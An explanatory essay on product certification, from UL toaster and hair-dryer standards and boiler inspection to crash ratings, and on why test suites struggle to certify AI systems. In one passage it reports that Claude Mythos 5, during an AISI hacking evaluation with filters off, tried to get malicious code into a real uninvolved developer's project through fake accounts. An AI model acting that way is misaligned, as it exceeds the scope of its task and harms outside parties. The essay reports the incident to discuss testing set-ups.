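# Product certification for AI systems, and what a test-suite certificate can show

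## What is product certification, and what would it certify in an AI system?

In product certification, an independent body checks a product against a written requirement. If the product meets it, the body issues a certificate and lets the maker put a mark on the product. Most people know certification from electrical appliances. The letters UL on the base of a toaster, for example, stand for Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation founded in 1894. Several people and companies now want to offer the same service for artificial intelligence (AI). One of them is Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google and co-author of a leading AI textbook.

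In Digital Disruption's November 2025 podcast episode *AGI Is Here*, Norvig recalled that the last technology the public expected to "kill everybody" was electricity. Then Underwriters Laboratories began to put "a little sticker on your toaster", and "because consumers trusted it, companies voluntarily submitted themselves for certification". Norvig, who sits on an AI safety board at Underwriters Laboratories, suggests the same might happen with AI.

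Norvig sees a role for law, companies' own policies and professional societies alongside independent certifiers, and he would consider certifying the engineers who build the most powerful models. He favors independent bodies because he thinks they may move faster than a government can. In an earlier webinar, Fiddler's *AI Safety in Generative AI with Peter Norvig*, he described UL certification as "completely optional" and made a more modest claim for the sticker, saying it meant the toaster was "probably not gonna kill" its owner. The strength of that assurance depends on what the certifier did before issuing the sticker, and for toasters the procedure is long and detailed.

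### How a toaster gets its mark

It starts with a written requirement. For American toasters this is UL 1026, which UL's *Household Electric Cooking and Food Serving Appliances* summarises as safety rules for household cooking appliances, overheating protection among them. The individual rules are very specific. Intertek's *Standard Update for UL 1026* describes a revision of January 2016 under which an automatic toaster must have a second control that cuts the power if the first one fails. (Intertek is a competing certifier. It tests to UL's standard and issues its own mark, so the body that writes a requirement and the body that certifies against it need not be the same.)

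A maker can leave out the second control if the toaster passes a fire test. An engineer disables the parts that would normally switch off the heating element, stretches two layers of cheesecloth 203 mm above the toaster and lets it run for 30 minutes. The engineer does this with one slice of white bread, a full load of bread, one frosted toaster pastry and a full load of pastries, then repeats all four tests on a second toaster. If the food or the cheesecloth catches fire, the toaster fails. The pastries must have strawberry filling, weigh about 52 grams each, and contain 15 to 17 grams of sugar and 190 to 210 calories. Because the test specifies its inputs this precisely, two laboratories should reach the same verdict on the same toaster.

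UL Solutions, the company that runs UL certification today, describes the steps around such tests in *FUStart* (2023), a guide for manufacturers. The applicant submits the product, and engineers test and inspect it. If it passes, the project engineer writes a report, and UL uses the results to draw up a detailed description of the approved construction. Before any testing began, customers had to agree to later factory inspections, according to a UL page archived in 2009.

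After a product passes the laboratory tests, an inspector may still need to check the factory's work. If the factory is new, the initial production run must pass this inspection before the maker may ship marked goods. The certificate, which is easy to confuse with the mark, is a dated statement that a named version of the product met named requirements. The mark is the label on the goods, which an appliance maker can print from UL-approved artwork.

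After issuing the certificate, the certifier continues to check the product, which is called surveillance. For appliances, UL's field engineers normally arrive unannounced, usually at least four times a year. According to UL, the inspector takes a random sample from the production line and compares it with the approved construction. UL Solutions' *Follow-Up Services* describes the aim as confirming that the product coming off the line "is the same (or meets the requirements)" as the one in the original evaluation. A maker can submit a proposed change in construction for review. If the inspector finds a mismatch, the maker can fix the goods, remove the mark or scrap the goods.

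A toaster can also lose its mark without changing. When the 2016 rules came in, Intertek's *SUN*, a notice to its customers, announced a review of every existing file and a deadline of 19 September 2017. After that date, Intertek would suspend the right to use the mark for any product not shown to meet the new rules. A later Intertek notice, with slightly reworded clauses, appears to have pushed the deadline back to November 2020. Introducing one toaster rule would then have taken nearly five years, which makes Norvig's hope for speed look less secure than his podcast remarks suggest.

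A product can pass a test without being certified. For *Toasters* (2008), a report to Britain's Electrical Safety Council, Intertek bought six toasters and checked them against the general provisions of the European standards. Five passed, but on the sixth, a stainless steel two-slice model, the engineer could touch live parts with a standard probe. Intertek wrote in the report that the results applied only to the sample tested and did not imply that the product had ever been under a certification programme. The five that passed received no certificate from the exercise, and it led to no factory visits.

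### Who may certify, and who checks the certifier

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes three parties that might vouch for a product such as a toaster. The maker can declare that the product meets the standard, which generally suits cases where a defect would do little harm or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. A buyer can run its own check, as a hotel chain might before ordering a thousand toasters. Only a statement from someone independent of both counts as certification. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) likewise lists makers and buyers among those who may test a product, but says neither may certify it.

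Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has compared AI evaluation to a car industry in which only the makers test their cars. The comparison appears in CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* as part of an argument for independent testing. In the primer's terms, he was describing a field that relied mostly on makers' declarations.

An independent certifier is not necessarily competent, so bodies called accreditors examine certifiers and recognise those they find competent and impartial. For product certifiers, they use an international standard called ISO/IEC 17065. In the United States, the workplace safety regulator OSHA plays a similar role by recognising private laboratories, auditing them and adding rules of its own. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditors themselves declare that they meet the standard for accreditors, although accreditors in different countries also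 assess one another.

Accreditation covers the certifier's work, but a competent certifier can still apply a poor requirement. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but omits the heating element. A certifier could apply that standard perfectly, and the buyer still wouldn't know whether the heating element, the part most likely to start a fire, is safe.

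Certifiers also certify management systems and people. A management system is how an organisation works towards an objective such as quality or information security. To certify one, an auditor compares the organisation's policies and records with a standard and checks that staff follow the policies. In personnel certification, the certifier assesses a person's skills, usually by examination. PJLA's *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026) lists a separate international standard for each kind of certifier, and the draft of ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025) has a separate annex for each kind of scheme, plus one for schemes that combine them.

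All three kinds of certification already exist for AI. UL Solutions certifies AI-enabled products, auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, and professional bodies certify people in AI governance. A company can truthfully advertise itself as "certified" based on any of them. ISO points out that law or contract makes certification compulsory in some industries, so it is less consistently voluntary than Norvig's account implies.

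### What a certifier could certify in AI

When certifying a toaster, it is obvious what the product is, but with AI it could be any of several things. UL told NIST that products with AI in them "present a unique challenge" to safety certification. An example from Norvig's webinar helps to distinguish these possibilities. The host, Krishna Gade, who runs Fiddler, a company that monitors AI models, described a chatbot that Fiddler was helping a health insurer build.

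The certifier could examine the model weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that determines how the model responds. The advantage is that one certificate would cover every product that uses the model. But the insurer's customers use the model together with instructions, documents to consult and perhaps a filter on its answers, and any of these can change a reply. A tester also has to run the model in some set-up, so a test result for "the model" partly reflects that set-up.

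A second candidate is the whole AI system, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and settings, as customers use it. This is the closest equivalent to the toaster on the shelf, but it is easy to change. The insurer might rewrite a line of the instructions, or its supplier might switch to a newer model. In a toaster factory, either would count as a change of construction, and customers would then be using a system that the certifier never tested.

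The certificate could be even narrower and cover a single deployment, such as the chatbot on an insurer's website, which answers that insurer's customers, with staff taking over difficult conversations. A certifier can test more of what matters when it knows who will use the system and what they will ask. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports that experts in genome editing and nanoscience similarly found risks hard to assess in the abstract but easier once they knew the particular use. However, the certificate would not cover other deployments, so a clinic that adopted the same chatbot to advise patients would need a new one.

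Instead of testing the chatbot itself, the certifier could audit the insurer's procedures for testing new versions, approving releases and handling complaints. Such a certificate can stay valid through many model updates because it does not depend on how any one version behaves. It shows customers that the insurer has a process for catching bad answers, but it is weak evidence about whether the next answer will be bad.

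These certificates would often go to different companies. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) separates the producers of AI technology from the producers of the "solutions" that others build on it. A developer might earn a certificate for its model, and the insurer might then mention it on the chatbot's page. The statement would be true, but many customers would think the certificate covered the chatbot.

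UL Solutions certifies something between the system and the deployment. In the company's *Building Trust in AI* (2026), its chief scientist, Robert Slone, said that a certified product has met the requirements "at a particular point in time, for a specific version and use case". He also said that the company's AI service, which works from a framework called UL 3115, currently consists entirely of document review. UL Solutions is therefore certifying a product, as with the toaster, but the evidence looks more like that of a management-system audit, so a buyer needs to ask both what was certified and what evidence was used.

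### The vocabulary of chatbot testing

A certifier that tests the insurer's chatbot needs some terms that the toaster engineer did not. Gade's example was a question about which well-known soft drink would improve a health condition. The right answer is that there is no scientific evidence that any soft drink does. When the question was worded slightly differently, text-davinci, an early OpenAI model, gave answers such as water and red wine.

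A **test case** is the question together with a rule for deciding whether the reply passes. The rule here might be that the chatbot must not recommend any drink as a treatment. The **judge** is the person or system that applies the rule. A person is slow. A simple program is fast but easily fooled. For example, a program that looks for the words "no scientific evidence" would pass a reply claiming there is no scientific evidence against red wine. Another AI model can also be the judge, and it handles varied wording better than a simple program but makes mistakes of its own. Sometimes the rule itself is hard to write. Norvig pointed out in the webinar that a bank's software has a right answer for each transaction, however complicated the regulations, but that for some pictures an AI system has to label, nobody knows whether the animal is a dog or a wolf.

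After the red wine answer, a sensible developer would fix the chatbot and keep the reworded question as a test case. A **regression suite** is a stored set of such test cases, many from past failures. The developer runs it on every new version, mainly to check whether old faults have come back.

The **operating profile** is the distribution of inputs and situations that the system meets in real use. For an insurer's system, it would include how often customers ask about claims, hospitals or drinks, and how often their questions are misspelt or angry. The **failure rate** is the probability that a use drawn from that profile ends in a defined failure, such as unfounded health advice. If that happens three times in every 10,000 questions, the failure rate is 0.03 per cent, and an insurer that receives 50,000 questions a day would give unfounded health advice about 15 times a day.

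The chatbot's pass rate on the regression suite is a different number. A suite might have 200 test cases, 40 of them about drinks because drinks once caused trouble. The chatbot could pass all 200 and still give the 15 bad answers a day on subjects that nobody thought to include. It could also fail 20, all on odd phrasings that customers rarely use, and do very little harm.

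## How did certification of electrical goods, boilers and cars develop, and did it reduce accidents?

Like AI systems, older products can pass a test and still be unsafe in use, and some of them have accident records going back more than a century. These records offer strong evidence that certification reduced accidents in one case, the hair dryer, and partial evidence for boilers. For cars, they show almost nothing about the effect of certification, mainly because so much else changed over the same years.

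### From the World's Fair to the stock exchange

In 1892 the fire insurers due to cover the World's Columbian Exposition, a fair opening in Chicago the next year, considered backing out. Builders had run miles of untried electrical wiring through halls of plaster and jute. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, the insurers sent for William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer in Boston, to inspect the wiring and exhibits. Merrill had already suggested to his employer, an association of Boston fire insurers, that someone should test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the association had rejected the idea. The fair's insurers issued the policies, at least partly because of Merrill's inspections.

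According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, the fair then ran without a major electrical fire. It did have other fires, including one that killed twelve firemen in the Cold Storage Building, where a badly designed smokestack collapsed. A year later, a blaze swept the empty fairgrounds.

In 1894 Merrill opened the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau above a Chicago fire patrol station, with $350 of equipment and money from two regional insurers' organisations. Its first report, dated 24 March, was on an asbestos paper that the maker described as fireproof and nonabsorbent. Merrill found that it was fireproof but absorbed moisture, and he would not call it an insulator. The bureau and other fire experts later helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. It resisted fire, as the tests showed, but it also killed people who inhaled it while mining, making or removing it, and no fire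 test would have detected that.

The bureau carried out 75 tests in 1895 on a budget of $3,000. It incorporated as Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901 and published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903. In 1906 it started its label service, which included factory inspections. It was issuing 50 million labels a year by 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923. In this period only about half of the products that makers submitted passed, and a typical test took about a month.

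In 1917 the organisation separated its finances from the fire insurers' national board and began to fund itself with fees from manufacturers, who paid whether their products passed or failed. People have argued ever since about whether manufacturers should pay their own certifier. The insurers kept some influence through councils of outside experts, many of them insurance men, who reviewed the laboratory's findings. A manager from the Hartford Fire Insurance Company also chaired the board from 1921 to 1938.

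The laboratory remained a single nonprofit organisation until 2012, when it moved testing and certification into a for-profit company that it owned. Since 2022 the group has consisted of two nonprofits, UL Research Institutes and UL Standards & Engagement (which writes the standards), and a for-profit certifier, UL Solutions. UL Solutions listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024.

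### How a voluntary label became hard to avoid

Insurers were the first to push for certified products. When a product passed, Underwriters Laboratories sent the result to insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins, and insurers used the label in judging risk. They also charged less to cover buildings that followed their safety codes and contained approved products, so a factory owner could save money by choosing labelled wire.

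The National Fire Protection Association, which Merrill led as president in 1910 and 1911, also built the laboratory's test data and conclusions into its codes and standards, including its electrical codes. States and cities have turned many of those codes into law, so a local inspector may look for a mark before approving an installation. Many large retailers also refuse to stock electrical goods without a mark.

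In the United States, the workplace safety regulator OSHA also requires employers to use tested and certified equipment for certain purposes. A product approved by a laboratory that OSHA recognises meets the requirement. Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Recognizes Norway Site for Product Safety Testing and Certification* (2026) describes a recent example. The certifier Nemko applied in July 2024 to add a site in Norway. OSHA staff visited in August 2025 and found some failings, and OSHA added the site in October 2026 once satisfied that Nemko had dealt with them. Recognition doesn't give a laboratory government authority, but employers have a legal reason to buy the goods it certifies.

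So Norvig may be right that certification is "completely optional" for a toaster used at home, but a manufacturer that also wants to sell to offices, building contractors and large retailers has much less choice.

### Hair dryers, the best evidence for a UL standard

Underwriters Laboratories credits itself with preventing "untold thousands of injuries and deaths". That may well be true, but it is hard to check for the early decades, because wiring, building codes and fire brigades were all changing at the same time. The effect of certification is easier to test on a single product with a single hazard.

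A hair dryer's heating element is usually a coil of bare live wire. If the dryer falls into a bath, current can flow through the water and kill the person in it, even when the switch is off. From October 1987, UL's standard for grooming appliances required protection against this when the switch was off, and from January 1991, whether it was on or off. Makers meet the rule with a circuit interrupter in the plug, which detects the stray current and cuts the power in a fraction of a second.

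The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011) gives the number of reported American deaths from hair dryers in contact with water. (The Commission is the federal agency for the safety of household goods.)

| Period | UL requirement for immersion | Reported electrocutions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–86 | None | 110 | 15.7 |
| 1987–90 | Protection with the switch off, from October 1987 | 39 | 9.75 |
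| 1991–97 | Protection with the switch on or off | 12 | 1.7 |
| 1998–2007 | Unchanged; most older dryers out of use | 3 | 0.3 |

At the rate of the early 1980s, the last of these periods would have had about 157 deaths instead of three. Deaths fell after each new requirement and kept falling as people threw out their old dryers, as one would expect if the plug was saving lives.

Still, the standard was only one of several measures. The National Electrical Code, the model code for American wiring, introduced the same requirement in 1990, and builders were fitting similar interrupters to bathroom sockets in new homes. The federal agency was also involved from early on, and says its recommendations for improving the UL standard "made a substantial impact". It also had powers that no private certifier has. Between 1991 and 2010 there were 30 recalls of dryers that lacked the protection, and in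 2002 the agency warned makers and importers that it would treat such dryers as defective. A rule that took effect in July 2011 made that position law. By then, the agency estimated, more than 95 per cent of the dryers on sale already complied.

The device in the plug probably caused most of the fall in deaths, and nearly every new dryer had one because of the standard and the certifiers. It is harder to say how many makers would have fitted it without the threat of a recall. The improvement came from a new requirement that addressed a known cause of death. The label itself can't have caused it, since the label was nearly eighty years old when UL revised the standard in 1985.

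### Steamboats and the test that inspectors lacked

Boiler inspection has a longer history and has been organised in more ways. A steam boiler holds steam under pressure, and it can explode if the metal gives way. Explosions were common enough on American rivers that in 1838 Congress passed its first safety law for private industry, which required steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected.

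*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), a draft economics paper, compared steamboat boiler explosions on the western rivers with the distance passengers and crew travelled. Its yearly figures average about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29 and about 8 in 1848–52, so boilers were getting much safer before any effective regulation. The 1838 law made no measurable difference. It gave inspectors no criteria for judging a boiler, and their only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn very little about whether a boiler would hold just by looking at it.

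A second law, in 1852, set up a federal inspection service. Inspectors had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. The law also required safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it, and let inspectors license engineers. Over the next eight years, there were on average about 2.3 explosions per billion person-miles.

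Some of that fall would have happened anyway, so Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward. They expected 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, but the actual figure was 2.2, more than three-quarters lower. For 1860 they expected 3.7, and the actual figure was still 2.2. On this estimate, the law had a large effect at first, but the effect shrank because the rate would have kept falling without it.

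There are reasons to be careful with this result, which rests on 36 yearly observations. When the economists moved the supposed date of the law to 1854 or 1856, they still found a drop, though a less significant one. Just before 1852, many boats had also acquired a new pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was stopped. Most explosions happened at or near docks, where the older pumps stopped with the engine and the boiler could run low. The pump and the pressure test probably both helped, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. Neither prevented the explosion of the steamboat Sultana in 1865, which killed more than 1,500 people.

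### Private boiler inspection in Britain

British factory owners tried voluntary boiler inspection. The historian Bartrip reports in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that recorded deaths from boiler explosions on land rose from 209 in the 1840s to 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester steam users founded an association to inspect its members' boilers for thirty shillings a boiler each year. Fairbairn said openly that the association was also meant to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

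At first the association lost no money if a boiler it had inspected blew up. Some owners stayed away for that reason, and from 1859 new companies competed by offering insurance along with inspection. These companies did lose money when an insured boiler blew up, but often too little to give their inspectors a better incentive. Many owners insured their boilers for only a nominal sum, perhaps £100, just to get a cheap inspection, and with so little at stake the insurer sometimes didn't inspect.

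Coverage was a bigger problem. In 1870 independent inspectors examined fewer than 20,000 of the country's estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, and they had no power to shut one down. An insurer could refuse to renew a policy, but the chairman of one company told a parliamentary committee that rejected boilers had stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. Owners also disliked stopping production for an internal examination, so some inspectors could examine only the outside.

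Inspected boilers had a good safety record, but Bartrip notes that the owners who paid for inspections may have been careful ones who would have kept their equipment in order anyway. If so, comparing inspected with uninspected boilers would overstate the effect of inspection.

Deaths fell after 1870, from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 a year in 1881–85, while the use of steam power grew. Bartrip finds the fall hard to explain. Makers had begun to use mild steel instead of wrought iron and to drill and rivet by machine. Managers and workers may have become more careful, doctors may have saved more of the injured, and from 1880 a new law made employers liable for some injuries to their workers. Private inspection may have contributed, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause, because more than four-fifths of boilers were outside the system in 1870. The Boiler Explosions Act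 of 1882 came after the worst years and provided only for inquiries after an explosion.

### The American boiler code

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the British model to the United States in 1866. Its policies paid for damage, so it had good reason to find defective boilers before they burst. Around the company's fiftieth anniversary, Fitch wrote in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for insurers, that inspection cost about half of all premium income. In 1915 inspectors recorded 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. They found cracked plates, corroded metal, overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. Fitch reported that inspection reduced insurers' losses relative to premiums. It must have prevented some explosions, though nobody can say how many of the boilers with dangerous defects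 would have failed.

The national toll still rose. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in March 1881, used Hartford's records to report 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by an engineer in California's inspection service, gives 400 to 500 deaths a year in the early 1900s. The rise doesn't show that inspection failed, because there were many more boilers and operators were running them harder. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives a typical working pressure of 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and 80 in 1890.

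In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in Hartford's magazine *The Locomotive*, dates the explosion to the 20th, while ASME's accounts give the 10th. Massachusetts then adopted the first state boiler code. Ohio followed after an explosion at Canton killed at least fifteen people in 1910, and other states wrote their own codes. The differences were a nuisance for makers, because a boiler that was legal in one state might not be legal in the next.

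ASME published a common boiler code, 114 pages long, in 1915. Some makers objected to its pressure limits, and one Philadelphia engineer accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. A central idea in such codes is the factor of safety, the ratio of a boiler's expected bursting pressure to its maximum permitted working pressure. In the rules that Cook compares, new boilers built to the ASME code needed a factor of five. California allowed 4.5 for existing boilers in their first ten years and required a higher factor as they aged. It required the highest factors for second-hand boilers and for the oldest boilers with overlapping seams, which could hide cracks.

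California made the code law in 1917. Western makers had worried that eastern firms would take over the market, but in the three years after the law passed, the state's largest maker built more boilers than in the previous ten, and about 30 per cent more cheaply. The state examined private inspectors for competence, accepted their inspections in place of its own and required them to send in reports. It also had to be told when an insurer cancelled a policy. Without such a rule, rejected boilers in Britain had kept running. In 1919 chief inspectors from several states and cities formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, whose aim was "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". Today 49 states and every Canadian province have written parts of the code into law, according to ASME.

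By contrast, accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels killed only nine people in 1998 and 21 in 1999, according to ACHR News' *Report Cites Causes of Boiler Accidents*. Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase* reports that deaths fell by a third in 2000, with only one attributed to faulty design or fabrication. Operator error and poor maintenance had become the main causes of accidents, which is roughly what one would expect if the design code had worked.

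But the two sets of figures are some ninety years apart. In that time, electric motors replaced steam in factories, welding replaced riveted seams, and compensation laws made employers pay for injuries. The code probably accounts for a good share of the improvement, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

St. Louis kept a version of the old arrangement, as it was exempt from the Missouri law requiring regular inspections of high-pressure boilers. In April 2017 a boiler the size of a van exploded at a box company there and landed in the offices of a neighbouring business. Claims Journal's *Experts Question Missouri City's Boiler Standards After Blast* (2017) reported three deaths in the first days, and the final toll was four. The explosion made the exemption hard to defend, though a single accident proves little about whether inspection works.

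### Crash ratings for cars

American motor insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. Since 1995 it has crashed new cars into barriers, measured the forces on the dummies inside and published a grade for each model. This is not quite certification, because makers don't need a good grade to sell a car. Under American law, they declare for themselves that their cars meet the federal safety standards. The grades influence makers because a bad grade is embarrassing and a good one can be used in advertising.

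In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit the Institute's ratings and its lobbying for airbags with "contributing to the 90% drop in deaths per mile over the 20th century". Dattani and Kvist founded a company that develops standards and audits for insuring AI, and Trout consulted for it, so they have a stake in the comparison.

The timing of the fall in road deaths does not fit their claim well. In the National Safety Council figures reprinted by Langlois and colleagues, the rate fell from about 18 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s to 6 in 1957. It had therefore fallen by two-thirds before the Institute existed. By 1987 the rate was 2.6, 86 per cent below its mid-1920s level, and the Institute had not yet published any crash-test grades. Its earlier research and its campaign for airbags may have helped towards the end of that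 period, but seat belts, federal standards, better roads and better emergency care also helped.

The grades may still have saved many lives since 1995, but the century-long trend is the wrong evidence for that. A fair test would compare how often drivers die in well-graded and badly graded cars of similar size in the same kind of crash.

### The sticker and what stood behind it

Fire insurers were the first to rely on the tests. They were Merrill's early backers, and he invited insurers to demonstrations in which light bulbs set paper lampshades alight. Norvig, in his short version of this history, leaves them out and says companies volunteered for testing because consumers trusted the sticker. Public recognition of the label added to an arrangement that insurers already funded and the law later supported.

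Trout and colleagues tell the story with insurers in the leading role, which is closer to the record but too generous to the insurers. Four conditions recur in the cases where accidents fell and inspection or certification can plausibly take some credit:

- **Visible losses.** A burst boiler or an electrocution in a bath was hard to miss and easy to trace to the product. This let people count the failures, and a single bad day could force a change in the law. Congress acted in 1838 after an explosion near Cincinnati killed about 150 people, at a time when river travel was in fact becoming safer.
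- **Agreed tests.** The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had authority but no criteria, and they achieved nothing measurable. Their successors had a pressure test that a boiler either survived or didn't.
- **A payer who lost money from errors.** Hartford spent half its premiums on inspection because it would have to pay for the explosions that its inspectors failed to prevent. The British insurers who had only £100 at risk behaved quite differently.
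- **Legal force.** Voluntary inspection in Britain reached fewer than one boiler in five, and probably missed the most dangerous ones. American states made owners submit to it.

Not all four items on the list are necessary, since the hair dryer, the clearest success, lacked one. By the 1980s, manufacturers' fees had funded UL for about seventy years, and no insurer stood to lose much from a death in a bathtub. A federal agency that counted the deaths and could order recalls seems to have filled the insurer's role. None of these cases shows that a voluntary mark alone greatly reduced accidents.

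## Why do a few tests cover a toaster but not an AI system?

A laboratory can vouch for millions of toasters after testing two. This usually works because toasters have some properties that engineers hardly need to think about. AI systems lack most of these properties, which is the main reason a certifier can't apply the same method unchanged.

### What an insulation test takes for granted

An American toaster normally runs on 120 volts. In a routine test of its insulation, an engineer applies a much higher voltage, typically about 1,000 volts, between the live parts and the metal casing for a minute. If the insulation holds, the toaster passes, and the certifier treats the result as true of every toaster of that design. This generalization depends on five assumptions.

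The engineer assumes that the units are alike, so insulation of the same material and thickness will also hold in toasters that weren't tested in the laboratory. Factory inspections help keep the units alike, and makers commonly run a quicker version of the test on every toaster they produce. The engineer also assumes that we know which direction makes a stress worse. Higher voltage is harder on insulation, so a pass at 1,000 volts also covers 120 volts and every other voltage below 1,000.

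The surroundings are limited too. A kitchen has a fairly steady mains supply, a modest range of temperatures and some steam, and a standard can allow for all of these. Hair dryers killed people in baths because the early requirements didn't account for people using them there. Certification also assumes that the design stays fixed, at least until the maker submits a change for review. Finally, the product must not react to being tested, and a toaster's insulation works equally well whether or not it is being tested.

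Even for toasters, the worst case isn't always obvious. The fire test in UL 1026 uses four loads of bread and pastries, presumably because nobody could be sure in advance which would burn most easily. But people put only a few kinds of food in a toaster, so four loads cover much of what it will heat.

### Identical copies in different set-ups

AI starts with an advantage over toasters, because two copies of a model's weights can be identical and no two toasters are. But people use the weights inside a larger system, which can be set up in many ways. A developer that offers ten optional features, each either on or off, allows 1,024 set-ups before any customer writes instructions.

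In a letter to NIST, UL (2021) described the risk of a "system of systems". An AI system runs on a computer, which is connected to a network and perhaps to sensors and controls, and any of these connections can cause something unexpected. UL thought many organisations might underestimate how hard it is to model the combinations.

A test that went wrong in July 2026 shows how much the set-up can matter. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well several models could hack into simulated networks. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 then tried to get malicious code into an uninvolved, real software developer's project. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reported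 no real-world harm. Ordinary customers use the model with the filters on, so the result does not show how often it would do this for them. Likewise, a clean result with the filters on would be little evidence of how the model behaves without them.

### One prompt, many answers

Even with the set-up fixed, a system may answer the same question differently on different runs. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A chatbot that usually gives sound advice about soft drinks might therefore recommend red wine now and then. If it does so in one run out of 20, it will pass a single run of that test case 95 per cent of the time.

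Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the most probable token, the output often varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to changes in the load on the server (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.

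Batch size matters because it can change the order in which the chip adds long lists of numbers, and computers round as they go. Suppose a computer kept only three digits and had to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it would get 100, because each 0.4 would be rounded away. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8 and then 101. Such a difference changes the model's choice of token only when two tokens are almost tied, but one changed token can change the rest of the answer.

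*The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the company's work, reports that a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers when the researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. After they changed the software so that the batch size no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for LMSYS's own version of this fix, compared with 61.5 per cent for the original.

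A certifier might well accept that drawback during testing, since it could then show a maker which reply had failed and reproduce it on demand. But repeatable output shows only how the system responds to one exact wording, and a customer will probably use a different one.

### No worst case to test

A toaster that passes the insulation test at 1,000 volts would also pass at any lower voltage. A certifier has no equivalent test for the insurer's chatbot, because nobody knows how to write a question so hard that any chatbot able to handle it could handle all the easier ones.

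A certifier also cannot try every prompt. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and that a prompt is exactly 20 tokens long, or about 15 English words. Each position can hold any of the 100,000 tokens, so there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts. Almost all are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁷⁰ made sense, 10³⁰ would remain, and a laboratory running a billion tests a second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all. Many real prompts are also much longer than 20 tokens.

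AI systems are hard to test mainly because their behaviour is often irregular, rather than because they have so many possible inputs. There are infinitely many voltages between zero and 1,000, but one test covers them all because insulation behaves in an orderly way. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, describes an AI model's output as "often a poorly behaved function of the inputs", so odd results can turn up where nobody expects them. A tester who gets correct answers to two similar inputs therefore can't assume a correct answer to a third that lies between them. Adelard thinks testing alone is very unlikely to give enough confidence in an AI component.

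The same applies to pictures. UL's letter cites an experiment in which Eykholt and colleagues stuck a few black and white stickers on a stop sign and got an image classifier to read it as a speed limit sign. Most drivers would still have seen a stop sign. UL's toaster standard specifies even the filling of the pastries, but UL told NIST that its "usual prescriptive approach" to product safety was "not practical" for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. Its standard for autonomous products asks the maker for a structured safety argument instead.

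### How much wording matters

Researchers have measured how much rewording a prompt changes a model's answers, and the effects range from trivial to serious. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances. Paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking, so a certifier comparing two products might rate the other one higher after rewording the test.

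The same review reports that Llama-2-70B-chat, one of Meta's older models, scored only 9.4 per cent with the worst prompt and about 45 points higher with the best. If the pass mark had been 50 per cent, the choice of prompt could have decided whether the model passed.

A language model can answer a question differently after an edit that doesn't alter the question's meaning. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, reports that trivial edits, such as relabelling the answer options, can change a model's answers more than 70 per cent of the time. Personality questionnaires have also given different results depending on whether letters or numbers marked the options.

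These figures are extreme cases, and newer models probably do better than Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that larger ones were generally less sensitive. Fine-tuning on examples of good answers and putting worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. But within the Llama 2 chat family, the spread of scores across prompts was slightly wider for the largest model than for the smallest.

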